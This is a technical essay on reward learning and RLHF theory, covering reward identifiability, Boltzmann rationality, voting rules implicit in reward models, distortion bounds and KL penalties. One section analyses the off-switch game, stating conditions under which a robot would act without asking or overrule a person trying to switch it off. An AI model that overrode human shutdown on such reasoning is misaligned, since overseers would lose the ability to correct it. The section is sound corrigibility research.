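The same construction works for any behaviour. In fact, any reward function fits any observed behaviour, because the planner could ignore rewards and just produce that behaviour. Nobody can therefore separate rewards from planners by observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions.

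The result so far is unsurprising, since it assumes nothing about planners. The paper's more original result is that the problem can't be solved by preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists normally do when theories fit equally well. The paper measures the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the person must together contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the behaviour itself. Each of the three explanations consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so it is close to the minimum length. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the rewards also takes very little code, so the opposite of any sensible explanation is about as simple as the original.

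A sensible account of a human being is probably longer. It would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture, supported by such examples. Their proofs also require a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible account was very short.

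They conclude that learning what people want requires "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

The Bradley-Terry model already contains one such assumption. Reversing the signs of both η and r leaves every choice probability unchanged, so only the requirement that η be positive excludes an anti-rational annotator. Hardly anyone would object to that requirement, but systematic errors are harder to deal with. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites evidence that annotators favour assertive answers over factual ones, because accuracy is hard to judge without outside help. Annotators may value assertiveness or be misled by it, and their votes would be the same either way. No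 value of η distinguishes the two, because η describes random errors, while a bias pushes every vote in the same direction. A developer who corrects for assertiveness has therefore decided that the preference for it is a mistake.

### The case for the Boltzmann form

The assumption that people choose each option with probability proportional to exp(η · r) is called Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics. For two options, it is the Bradley-Terry model. Part of its appeal is that it gives simple formulas for fitting a reward model.

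Jeon and colleagues give a more principled argument, which starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", meaning that they look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. They model this by assuming that a person's average score is some amount ε below the best available. Many patterns of choice would produce that average, so they select the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out, on the grounds that it adds no further assumptions. A standard result shows that this pattern is the Boltzmann form, with exactly one value of η for each ε, and that η falls as ε rises.

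For two answers one point apart, ε is the probability of picking the worse one. An ε of 0.27 corresponds to η = 1, and an ε of 0.007 to η = 5. The equivalence makes η easier to interpret but no easier to measure, because calculating how far a person falls short of the best score requires knowing the scores. People's actual errors also need not follow the entropy principle, which describes how to reason with limited information.

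Other theories of error give different scores. According to the same survey, Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that people follow the Boltzmann form 90% of the time and choose completely at random otherwise. Under that assumption, a 60% vote implies a gap of 0.45 points instead of 0.41, and a 94% vote implies 4.49 instead of 2.75. The first gap grows by a tenth and the second by almost two thirds, so changing the unit cannot convert one set of scores into the other.

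An observer can infer how much better one option is than another only from the pattern of people's errors. If someone always picks A over B, the observer learns that A is better but not how much better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for people who are still learning what they like. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss approaches zero over time, the observer can identify the learner's best option, but no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards. If the learner's choices instead approach the Boltzmann form, the observer can recover the sizes by counting how often the learner picks each option, after fixing η and the total of the rewards.

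*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that human errors are often systematic. The wording of a question affects people's answers, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Many decisions are also too complicated for anyone to work out the best option, so people rely on rules of thumb. Adding known biases to the model one at a time would leave out those that psychologists have yet to discover, and learning the biases from behaviour leads back to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

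As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose "resource rationality", which treats errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. A machine would then give more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. They suggest that this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it limits the possible planners in a different way from simplicity. It does exclude the anti-rational planner, because it assumes that people are trying to get what they want. That assumption is itself normative, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues openly count the normative appeal of resource rationality in its favour.

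They also object to the score itself. They describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Such a person may be unable to rank the options. If people in this position split 50–50, the Bradley-Terry model gives both options the same score, as it would for two equally good brands of tea. But someone who finds two teas equally good would choose whichever was slightly cheaper, while a small payment would probably not decide whether someone emigrates.

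### The off-switch game

An assumption about human error can also determine whether a machine accepts correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot considering an action whose value to a person, U, is uncertain. The robot aims to do what is best for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

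If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person stops only harmful actions. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The paper then allows the person to make mistakes, and lets the action proceed with probability σ(ηU). (Its β is a temperature, equal to 1/η.)

A simplified case shows how η can determine whether the robot defers. Suppose the robot is 75% sure that U = 1 and otherwise expects U = −1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average, and waiting is worth σ(η) − 0.25. Waiting is therefore better only if σ(η) exceeds 0.75, which requires η above about 1.10. The robot would act without asking if its designer assumed η = 1, but would wait if its designer assumed η = 1.2. In this two-value case, the robot should defer if the person is more likely to be right than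 the robot is. A robot that was 95% sure would defer only if η were above about 2.94.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

v · E[η · a(1 − a)] − |μ| · P(override),

where a is the probability that the person lets the action proceed, E is the average over possible values of U, and an override is any decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of what the person knows. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides happened at random. More uncertainty about U favours waiting. In the extreme case where the robot is certain of U, it should wait only if the person never makes mistakes.

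Sometimes a machine should not defer. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child a large red off switch. Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would make it more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The choice of formula matters here too, because the Boltzmann form assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. At η = 1, a person is right 73% of the time when U is 1 or −1, and 99.995% of the time when it is 10 or −10. A toddler's judgment does not improve with the stakes, and an adult's may not either if the dangerous actions are also the hardest to understand. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to arbitrary patterns of belief and error, and describes the original assumptions as typically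 unrealistic.

Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when η is unknown. A low η keeps a machine from reading too much into people's mistakes while it learns what they want, but in this game it makes the machine more likely to overrule people who try to stop it. A designer who cannot measure η has to decide whether obeying a mistaken person is worse than overruling a person who is right.

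## Proofs about combining people who disagree

Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, so the fitting has to turn conflicting votes into a single ranking of answers. Results from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, show which voting rule this fitting is equivalent to and how much average welfare it can lose.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

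Suppose 55% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote, because most people rank it first.

A reward model would still rank B first. If annotators see each pair equally often, fitting the Bradley-Terry model with η = 1 gives scores of 0 for C, 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B. These scores imply that 63% of people prefer B to A, although only 45% do. After training at λ = 0.1 from a reference model that gives all three answers equally often, the optimal model answers B 99.5% of the time.

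This happens because the fitted model ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. B gets 45% of the votes against A and all the votes against C, an average of 72.5%. A gets 55% against both B and C, so its average is 55%.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let D(z) be the probability that developers draw answer z for a comparison, and P(y over z) the share of people who prefer y to z. At the best fit, a small change in any score r(y) makes no difference to the loss. Setting that derivative to zero gives, for every answer y,

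Σ D(z) · P(y over z) = Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where both sums run over all answers z. The left side is y's Borda score, counting a comparison of y with itself as a tie. The right side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises whenever r(y) rises. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score. Another value of η would rescale the scores without reordering them. The proof assumes unlimited votes and a model flexible enough to give every answer its own score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

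Borda's rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject. In the example, 45% rank A last and nobody ranks B last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the classic criticism is that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Whether that is a fault depends on how strongly people feel, which rankings don't measure. If the 55% barely prefer A to B and the 45% detest A, then B is a sensible compromise.

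The result also depends on which answers developers show annotators. If C makes up less than 10% of the answers drawn for comparison, A overtakes B, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. The sampling temperature can therefore change the winner before any training. Suppose the reference model writes C 5% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, with each answer one token long. Comparisons drawn at T = 1 put A first. At T = 2, C's share rises to 14% and B comes first. Near-duplicate answers have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model may paraphrase the same substantive answer many times, and the number of paraphrases can then influence the scores of other answers.

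### Majority labels and smoothed voting rules

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects keep only the majority label for each pair and treat the disagreement as noise. Doing this before fitting replaces Borda's rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first.

Majority labels make a 51–49 split look the same as a 99–1 split. If A beats B in every label, a larger gap between their scores always fits the labels better, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops. A developer who then sets λ is weighing divergence against scores whose size is partly arbitrary.

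An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design loss functions that aim at particular voting rules. One approximates Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. The loss for each vote is

σ(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))/τ),

where τ is yet another temperature. As τ approaches 0, the loss becomes 1 for each vote that the scores contradict and 0 for each vote they match. An and colleagues prove that the best-fitting ranking then approaches Kemeny's, or the nearest to it that the model can represent.

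Their second loss is meant to approximate Copeland's rule. It uses a curve that flattens at large gaps and a separate penalty on those gaps. Their proof that it favours the majority's choice covers only one pair at a time. Across many pairs, the result depends heavily on the smoothing settings. If the curve becomes a step and the penalty vanishes, the loss counts the votes that the ranking contradicts, which is Kemeny's criterion again. If the penalty is heavy and all pairs are equally common, the loss ranks answers by Borda score. A developer who tunes these settings for stable training may therefore change the voting rule without noticing.

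An and colleagues tested the losses only on synthetic votes over five to nine options. The Kemeny version always chose the Condorcet winner when there was one, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit often didn't.

### How much welfare votes can lose

Each of these rules can pick an answer that gives people much less, on average, than they could have had. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the worst case. It gives each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and assumes that people choose by the Bradley-Terry model, all with the same η (their β). A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people may get half of what was possible.

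When the range of utilities is fixed, η determines how often someone picks the best possible answer over the worst possible one. This η is people's actual consistency, regardless of what the developer assumes.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

even with unlimited voters. This is about 1.08 at η = 1 and 2.53 at η = 5.

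The proof constructs a population whose votes can't be used to identify the answer with the highest average utility. Take η = 5 and suppose that 19.9% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining 80.1% give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the first group nearly always votes for it, the second group votes against it 62% of the time, and the overall vote splits exactly 50–50. All other pairs also tie, because everyone values those answers equally. The votes are the same whichever answer is special, so if there are many answers, no method can reliably find it. The special answer has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080, a ratio of 2.48. Weakening the second group's preference further, and resizing the groups to keep the ties, raises the ratio to 2.53.

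If each person makes several comparisons, an elaborate method might find the special answer from patterns within each person's choices. The bound still applies to any method that gives an answer at most an equal share of the probability when that answer loses a majority vote against each of the others. Gölz and colleagues say that Borda's rule and many other rules that theorists consider desirable meet this condition.

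### Why mistakes are informative

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently because people's mistakes show how much they care. In the example, a member of the first group has ten times as much at stake as a member of the second. The table shows how far each one's chance of voting for their preferred answer exceeds 50%.

| η | Utility gap of 1 | Utility gap of 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
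| 1 | 23.1 points | 2.5 points | 9.3 |
| 5 | 49.3 points | 12.2 points | 4.0 |
| 50 | 50.0 points | 49.3 points | 1.0 |

At η = 1, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the whole range, so a person's average influence on the vote is almost proportional to how much they have at stake. At η = 50, both people nearly always vote for the answer they prefer, so the vote totals no longer reflect the difference in their stakes. Classical voting theory assumes that people choose without error, and in that setting the distortion of even the best rules grows with the number of options.

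Annotators' mistakes are informative only if they make more of them when less is at stake, so developers shouldn't conclude that they need careless annotators. A tired annotator may click at random even on questions that matter a great deal. Developers also need more votes when the votes are noisy, because telling a 52.5% preference from an even split takes many more votes than telling a 62% preference from one. The theory also gives everyone the same η, which assumes a way of comparing one person's utility with another's.

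The ratio depends on where the utility scale sets zero. Adding one point to everyone's utilities would leave every choice unchanged, but the ratio would fall from 2.48 to 1.11. Distortion is more useful for comparing methods on the same scale than for measuring harm.

### Nash learning and standard RLHF

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two players instead of scoring answers. Each player chooses a probability distribution over answers and draws an answer from it. A random person picks between the two answers, and each player wants theirs to be picked. In equilibrium, each player has a distribution that no other distribution beats more than half the time, and developers train the model towards it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the model always gives it. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model gives each of the three some of the time.

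Gölz and colleagues prove that this method reaches the bound D(η) exactly. Let U(π) be the average utility of a model's answers. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

The 1/4 is the logistic curve's slope at its steepest point, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η. Let π_N be the Nash model and π* the model with the highest average utility. π* cannot beat π_N more than half the time, so averaging the inequality over people and answers gives

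0 ≤ η(U(π_N)/4 − ℓ · U(π*)).

Hence U(π*)/U(π_N) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(η). The method never uses η, so developers don't need to know it.

For standard RLHF without a KL limit, the corresponding proof has to use the inequality twice, so the guarantee is only D(η)². Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which RLHF does worse than D(η), but RLHF's exact distortion is unknown. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

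| η | Best answer chosen over worst | Nash learning (the best possible guarantee) | RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

A KL limit widens the difference between Nash learning and RLHF. Gölz and colleagues cap the divergence instead of penalizing it, but they prove that every penalty weight λ corresponds to some cap. Nash learning keeps its distortion guarantee of D(η), measured against the best model within the same cap, while the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η.

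Their construction has three answers. In a version with η = 5, 97.5% of people give answer c a utility of 1, answer a 0.2 and answer b 0. The other 2.5% give answer b a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Almost all the comparisons involve answer c. Because the few people who value answer b strongly prefer it, it beats answer c in 3.1% of comparisons, while answer a beats answer c in only 3.0%, so the reward model scores answer b above answer a. The reference model almost never writes answer c, and the cap keeps the trained model from moving there. It moves to answer b instead, which has an average utility of 0.025, compared with 0.195 for answer a. That ratio of 7.8 is worse than any possible at η = 5 without a cap. If annotators had compared answers a and b directly, they would have chosen answer a 71% of the time.

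This failure requires a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and those the reference model writes. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' answers may well have this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the reference model. If developers choose the two answers in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently, RLHF has no finite guarantee at any η.

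These proofs don't help a developer choose λ. A model trained with a huge λ stays at the reference model and meets the Nash guarantee trivially, because the guarantee compares it only with models that are no further from the reference model.

### Extra assumptions and extra information

The lower bound covers every possible population, so a method can do better if developers are willing to assume something about how people disagree. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for any given amount, as many people have utilities above the average by that amount as below it.

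Under this assumption, the majority prefers whichever answer in a pair has the higher average utility. If the averages are equal, symmetry makes the vote a tie, and raising one answer's average can only raise its share of the vote. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the usual logarithmic loss with a count of the votes that the scores predict incorrectly, and prove that minimizing this count recovers the ranking by average utility. Kemeny's criterion uses the same count, so the loss has two justifications, one based on fairness between voters and the other on estimating an average.

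Aouad and colleagues also explain how the usual loss weights people with strong preferences. When differences between answers follow a normal distribution and utility is linear in the answers' features, the fitted preferences are an average of individual preferences, weighted by the variance of each person's choices. That variance is 0.25 for someone who picks an answer 50% of the time and about 0.01 for someone who picks it 99% of the time. In this formula, the weight shrinks only as fast as the preference grows, so the influence of people with strong preferences levels off without disappearing, although Aouad and colleagues write that the people who care most are ignored in the limit.

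If 70% of people prefer one option by one point and 30% prefer another by three points, the second has the higher average, but the first gets 52.6% of the votes, so both the usual method and the sign estimator would pick it. Symmetry fails when disagreement is lopsided, as it is here, where the minority cares much more than the majority. A developer can't tell from single votes whether symmetry has failed. But in simulations that used artificial personas calibrated to real people and did not impose symmetry, the sign estimator disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the usual method.

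A provider can also use what it knows about its users. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider chatbots that can see custom instructions, settings and stored memories, and so can tailor their answers to different people. If two equally common kinds of user want opposite answers, any policy that can't tell them apart satisfies half of them on average, while a policy that can tell them apart can satisfy everyone.

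Their algorithm starts from a list of groups fixed in advance, which may overlap, and needs one comparison per user. It achieves D(η) for every group on the list at once, measured against the welfare that the best single distribution of answers for that group would give it. Overlap makes this hard because someone who belongs to three groups still gets only one distribution, and training separately on every combination of K groups could mean 2^K training problems. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

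Brodkey and colleagues prove that D(η) is still the best possible factor if group membership is unrelated to what people want. They prove a much stronger guarantee for like-minded groups. Apart from sampling error, a group loses at most D(η) − 1 times the average welfare its members give up by sharing the best single distribution instead of each having their favourite. At η = 5, a group whose members give up 0.02 points on average by sharing loses at most about 0.03 more. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

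The guarantee covers only the groups that somebody put on the list. It also concerns what people like, so for questions of fact it could mean giving each group the misconception it prefers.

### Weighing the worst-off against the best-off

All the guarantees so far concern average utility, but the aggregation parameter α allows other goals. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* combines people's separate scores r_i with a log-average-exponential rule, which gives their plain average at α = 0 and moves towards the lowest score as α falls below 0.

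As before, answer A scores 2, 2 and −1 for three people, but answer B now scores 0.8 for each of them. B's combined score is therefore 0.8 at every α. A's combined score is 1 at α = 0, so A ranks higher there, but it is about 0.004 at α = −1, so B ranks higher there. The two scores are equal near α = −0.19, where (1/α) · ln[(2e^(2α) + e^(−α))/3] equals 0.8. If B scored 0.5 for each person, as in the earlier example, they would be equal near α = −0.46.

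The paper justifies its rules by six axioms from social choice theory. Theorists usually derive a rule of this form from conditions such as these:

- Raising one person's score never lowers the combined score.
- Exchanging two people's scores makes no difference.
- Small changes in the scores never make the combined score jump.
- People who are indifferent between two answers have no effect on which ranks higher.
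- Adding the same amount to everyone's scores does not change the ranking.
- Narrowing the gap between two people, by moving some score from the better-off to the worse-off, never lowers the combined score.

With at least three people, the first five conditions lead to this family of rules but don't determine α. The sixth excludes positive values of α, which reward inequality. Someone who accepts all six still has to choose between α = 0, α = −0.19 and α = −1,000.

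One way to choose α is to consider how much an extra point should count for different people. Under this rule, a small gain for person i counts in proportion to exp(α · r_i). At α = −0.19, it counts 1.8 times as much for someone whose r_i is −1 as for someone whose r_i is 2. At α = −1, it counts 20 times as much. People may well have opinions about these ratios even if they have none about α.

The ratios depend on numbers that can't be read off from votes. Doubling the assumed η halves every fitted score, which moves the switch in the example from −0.19 to −0.38. The level of each person's scores also matters. Adding 3 to both of the third person's scores changes neither that person's choices nor the winner at α = 0. But A now scores 2 for everyone, while B scores 0.8, 0.8 and 3.8, so at α = −1 A wins by 2 to 1.18, having lost before the change. Any α other than 0 requires somebody to decide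 who is badly off to begin with, which can't be determined from comparisons between answers.

The same paper also considers asking annotators for a probability for each answer instead of a choice. It shows that an equivalent family of rules can pool these reports, and it gives a payment scheme under which honest reporting is each annotator's best strategy. Using the logarithm of each reported probability as its score fixes the levels, because each person's probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose one annotator gives A 90% and another gives it 20%, B gets the rest, and the model answers in proportion to exp(r). At α = 1, the model averages the reports and answers A 55% of the time, as if it picked an annotator at random and answered with that person's probabilities. At α = 0, it multiplies the reports for each answer, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives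 A 60%.

### Proportional shares and majority rule

Standard RLHF and Nash learning, without a KL penalty, both give the more popular of two answers every time, even if it wins by 51 to 49. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a rule that divides the model's outputs more nearly in line with public opinion. For each answer, let u be its share of the votes against its strongest rival. The model then gives each answer with probability proportional to

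u · exp(κu).

(The paper uses β for κ, and its α, which measures proportionality, is unrelated to the α above.) At κ = 0, the shares are proportional to u. As κ grows, the model concentrates on the answer with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

The rule uses u because it is an upper limit on the share of people who rank an answer first. Those people vote for the answer against every rival, so they can't outnumber its votes in its worst contest. Their exact share often can't be recovered from pairwise votes. Kim and colleagues describe one population split evenly between the rankings ABC, BAC and CAB, and another in which two thirds rank ABC and one third rank CBA. The votes between each pair of answers are the same in both populations, but a third of people rank B first in the first population and nobody does in the second. At κ = 0, their rule chooses A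 half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. In both populations, each answer's probability of being chosen is at least three quarters of its first-choice share.

Applied to the opening example, in which 55% rank ABC and 45% rank BCA, the methods give these results:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, λ = 0.1, even reference model | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nash learning without a KL limit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
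| Proportional rule, κ = 0 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Proportional rule, κ = 10 | 76.9% | 23.1% | 0% |

Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both be proportional and always choose the majority winner. By proportional they mean only that each answer's probability is at least some positive fraction of its first-choice share. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 40% prefer B. A rule that always chooses the majority winner never gives B, but a proportional rule must sometimes give B because it is the first choice of 40%. This result is simpler than the famous impossibility theorems about voting, and it needs only two answers, so better algorithms or more data won't remove the conflict.

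Proportional shares also limit what people can gain by misrepresenting their views. Suppose 30% rank ABC, 45% rank BAC and 25% rank CAB. A has the highest Borda score, but if the 45% group pretends to rank A last, B wins outright. Under the proportional rule at κ = 0, a group that is a fraction w of the population can never raise its favourite's share above (1 + w)/2, which is 72.5% here, and the highest share it can reach is often much lower.

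Making the rule more proportional makes its picks less popular. Using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, Kim and colleagues found that people preferred the rule's pick to a random film 60% of the time at κ = 0 and 78% at large κ, which matched RLHF. Over the same range, the lowest ratio of any film's probability to its first-choice share fell from 0.49 to 0. They found the same trade-off when they trained a small language model on synthetic preferences among ten colours, where the ratio fell from 0.088 at κ = 0 to 0.024 at κ = 0.0001. A κ that small changes the odds in the formula by at most 0.01%, so most of that drop must come from the training or the measurement.

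### Choosing α and κ

The extreme values are the easiest to defend. α = 0 maximises average utility, which utilitarians favour. A very negative α prioritises the worst-off person, as some egalitarians would want, but it also gives any one annotator something close to a veto, even if their scores come from a few careless clicks. κ = 0 treats votes as claims to a share of the outputs, and a very large κ is majority rule. The axioms help much less with the values in between, because they describe a family of rules and don't give a developer a reason to pick a particular number, such as α = −0.5 or κ = 3.

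A developer could instead choose κ by working backwards from a case that people can judge. With two answers, the odds of the majority's answer under the proportional rule are p/(1 − p) · exp(κ(2p − 1)), where p is the majority's share. If people agree that a 60% majority should get 75% of the outputs, κ must be about 3.5. If they think it should get 95%, κ must be about 12.7. Reproducing the 98.3% that standard training gave at λ = 0.1 would require a κ of about 18. A κ of 3.5 would give a 51% majority about 53% of the outputs, so people should check more than one case before they settle on a value of κ.

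κ is easier to set this way than α because it acts on shares of votes, which have no unknown scale. Changing the assumed η makes no difference to it. The drawback is that a vote share says little about how strongly people feel, so a rule based on it treats a mild preference and a desperate one almost alike when people choose consistently. α can take the difference into account, but only after someone has decided how to measure it.

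Developers could also ask the public to choose α or κ. People would probably disagree, so the developers would need a rule for combining their answers.

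## Proofs about the effects of the KL penalty

The KL coefficient, λ, also affects how far a majority prevails, but developers seldom justify it in those terms. Researchers have given several explanations for the penalty, and these imply different values of λ for a perfect reward model.

### Prior, insurance or deference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior, the probabilities held before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales. The optimum of RLHF has the same form, with exp(r/λ) as the evidence. On this view, the penalty belongs in the objective even when the reward model is perfect. Without it, the optimal model gives only the top-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues would not want that even if the answer really were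 the best one, partly because a model's spread of answers shows how uncertain it is.

Taken strictly, this view makes the usual values of λ hard to defend. Someone who starts with even odds and receives evidence favouring A by 1.5 to 1 should be 60% sure of A. At λ = 0.1, the model gives A 98.3% of the time, as if it had received the same evidence ten times. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings. The reference model is also an odd prior, because its probabilities partly reflect how often people write something, and common answers aren't necessarily good.

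*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty as protection against errors in the reward model. On this view, the choice of λ rests mostly on a factual judgment about how accurate the reward model is. A developer should lower λ as the reward model improves, and a perfect reward model would need no penalty. Anyone who wants varied answers for their own sake needs a separate argument for them.

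Whatever the developer's reason for using it, the penalty also keeps the trained model close to the reference model's tendencies, which come from whatever was in the pre-training text and from the people who wrote the example answers. If B's supporters post online more than A's, B may start out more probable than A, and a large λ keeps it that way. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of Korbak and colleagues' paper, calls staying close to existing data principled for a model meant to predict the world. That seems right for a model of what people say, but it is less convincing for a model that advises them, because how often an opinion appears online is a poor measure of its merit or even its popularity.

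### Matching a 60–40 split

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, work out what it would take for a model to reproduce the division of opinion among annotators. They call a model "preference matching" if it gives each answer with probability

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where the sum runs over all answers y′. With two answers and η = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry vote share, so a 60–40 split among annotators becomes a 60–40 split among the model's answers. They want this only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

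The optimum of standard RLHF has this form in general only if λ = 1 and the reference model gives every answer equally often. For another assumed η, the first condition becomes λ = 1/η. The table shows what happens when 60% of people prefer A and the reference model is uneven.

| Reference model's share of A | Trained share at λ = 1 | Trained share at λ = 0.1 | λ that would give 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
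| 1% | 1.5% | 36.8% | 0.08 |
| 20% | 27.3% | 93.5% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 85.7% | 99.6% | none |

In the last row, no λ makes the model match the votes, because training always raises the share of the higher-scoring answer and A's share is already too high. A developer who wanted a match would need a different λ for each prompt, and for some prompts no λ would work.

To find a penalty that does work, Xiao and colleagues add an unknown function R(π(y)) to each answer's score and look for the R that makes the preference-matching model optimal. At an optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must leave the objective unchanged, so the quantity

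r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y) · R′(π(y))

has to be the same for every answer. In a preference-matching model, r(y) equals ln π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this and integrating gives R(π) = −ln π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −ln π is the entropy of the model's answers, which measures how spread out they are.

Other measures of distance from the reference model don't remove the bias. For instance, swapping the two models in the KL divergence gives A 59.8% at λ = 1 even when the reference model is evenly split, and an uneven reference model still skews the result.

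Without a reference model, an entropy bonus rewards a model for writing meaningless strings, because these vastly outnumber sensible answers. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, with the bonus alone, its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. They therefore apply the entropy term only to text whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and use the ordinary KL penalty with λ = 1 for everything else. The reference model then determines what counts as sensible language, but not the balance among sensible answers.

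They tested this version by generating pairs of answers and comparing the language model's relative probabilities for each pair with the reward model's preferences. A divergence of 0 would be a perfect match. At λ = 1, the divergence for Llama-2-7B fell 29%, from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57, and for OPT-1.3B it fell 41%, from 1.16 to 0.68. But 1.57 is still far from a match. A model would have the same divergence if it always picked an answer that the reward model gives a 21% chance of being preferred. Llama's answers also more than doubled in average length, and their measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term is supposed to raise it.

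In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the reference model gives almost all the probability to one answer of a pair, and the trained model then does not reflect the views of people who prefer the other. In their experiments, the reference model's relative probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that answer length causes the difference, because each token lowers an answer's probability.

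We can conclude less about opinions from this than it seems, because a particular 200-word case for B is far less probable than a particular sentence for A, even if the reference model argues for B just as often. The definition of preference matching has a similar weakness. If A has three equally good phrasings and B has one, a model that matches preferences over exact wordings gives A 82% of the time instead of 60%.

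### A target that is already concentrated

Researchers often blame the loss of variety after training on poor exploration or faulty optimization. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that it is often the correct solution to the stated objective. At the optimum, the odds between any two answers satisfy

ln(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = ln(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/λ.

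Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and one scores 0.1 points higher. At λ = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the higher-scoring answer becomes e^100 (about 10^43) times as likely as the other. More computing power or better data wouldn't change this, because a perfectly trained model would have these odds.

Equal scores cause a different problem. Developers who train models on mathematics usually score correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. The last term is then zero for any two correct answers, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model for any λ, and a valid but unusual method stays just as rare relative to the common one.

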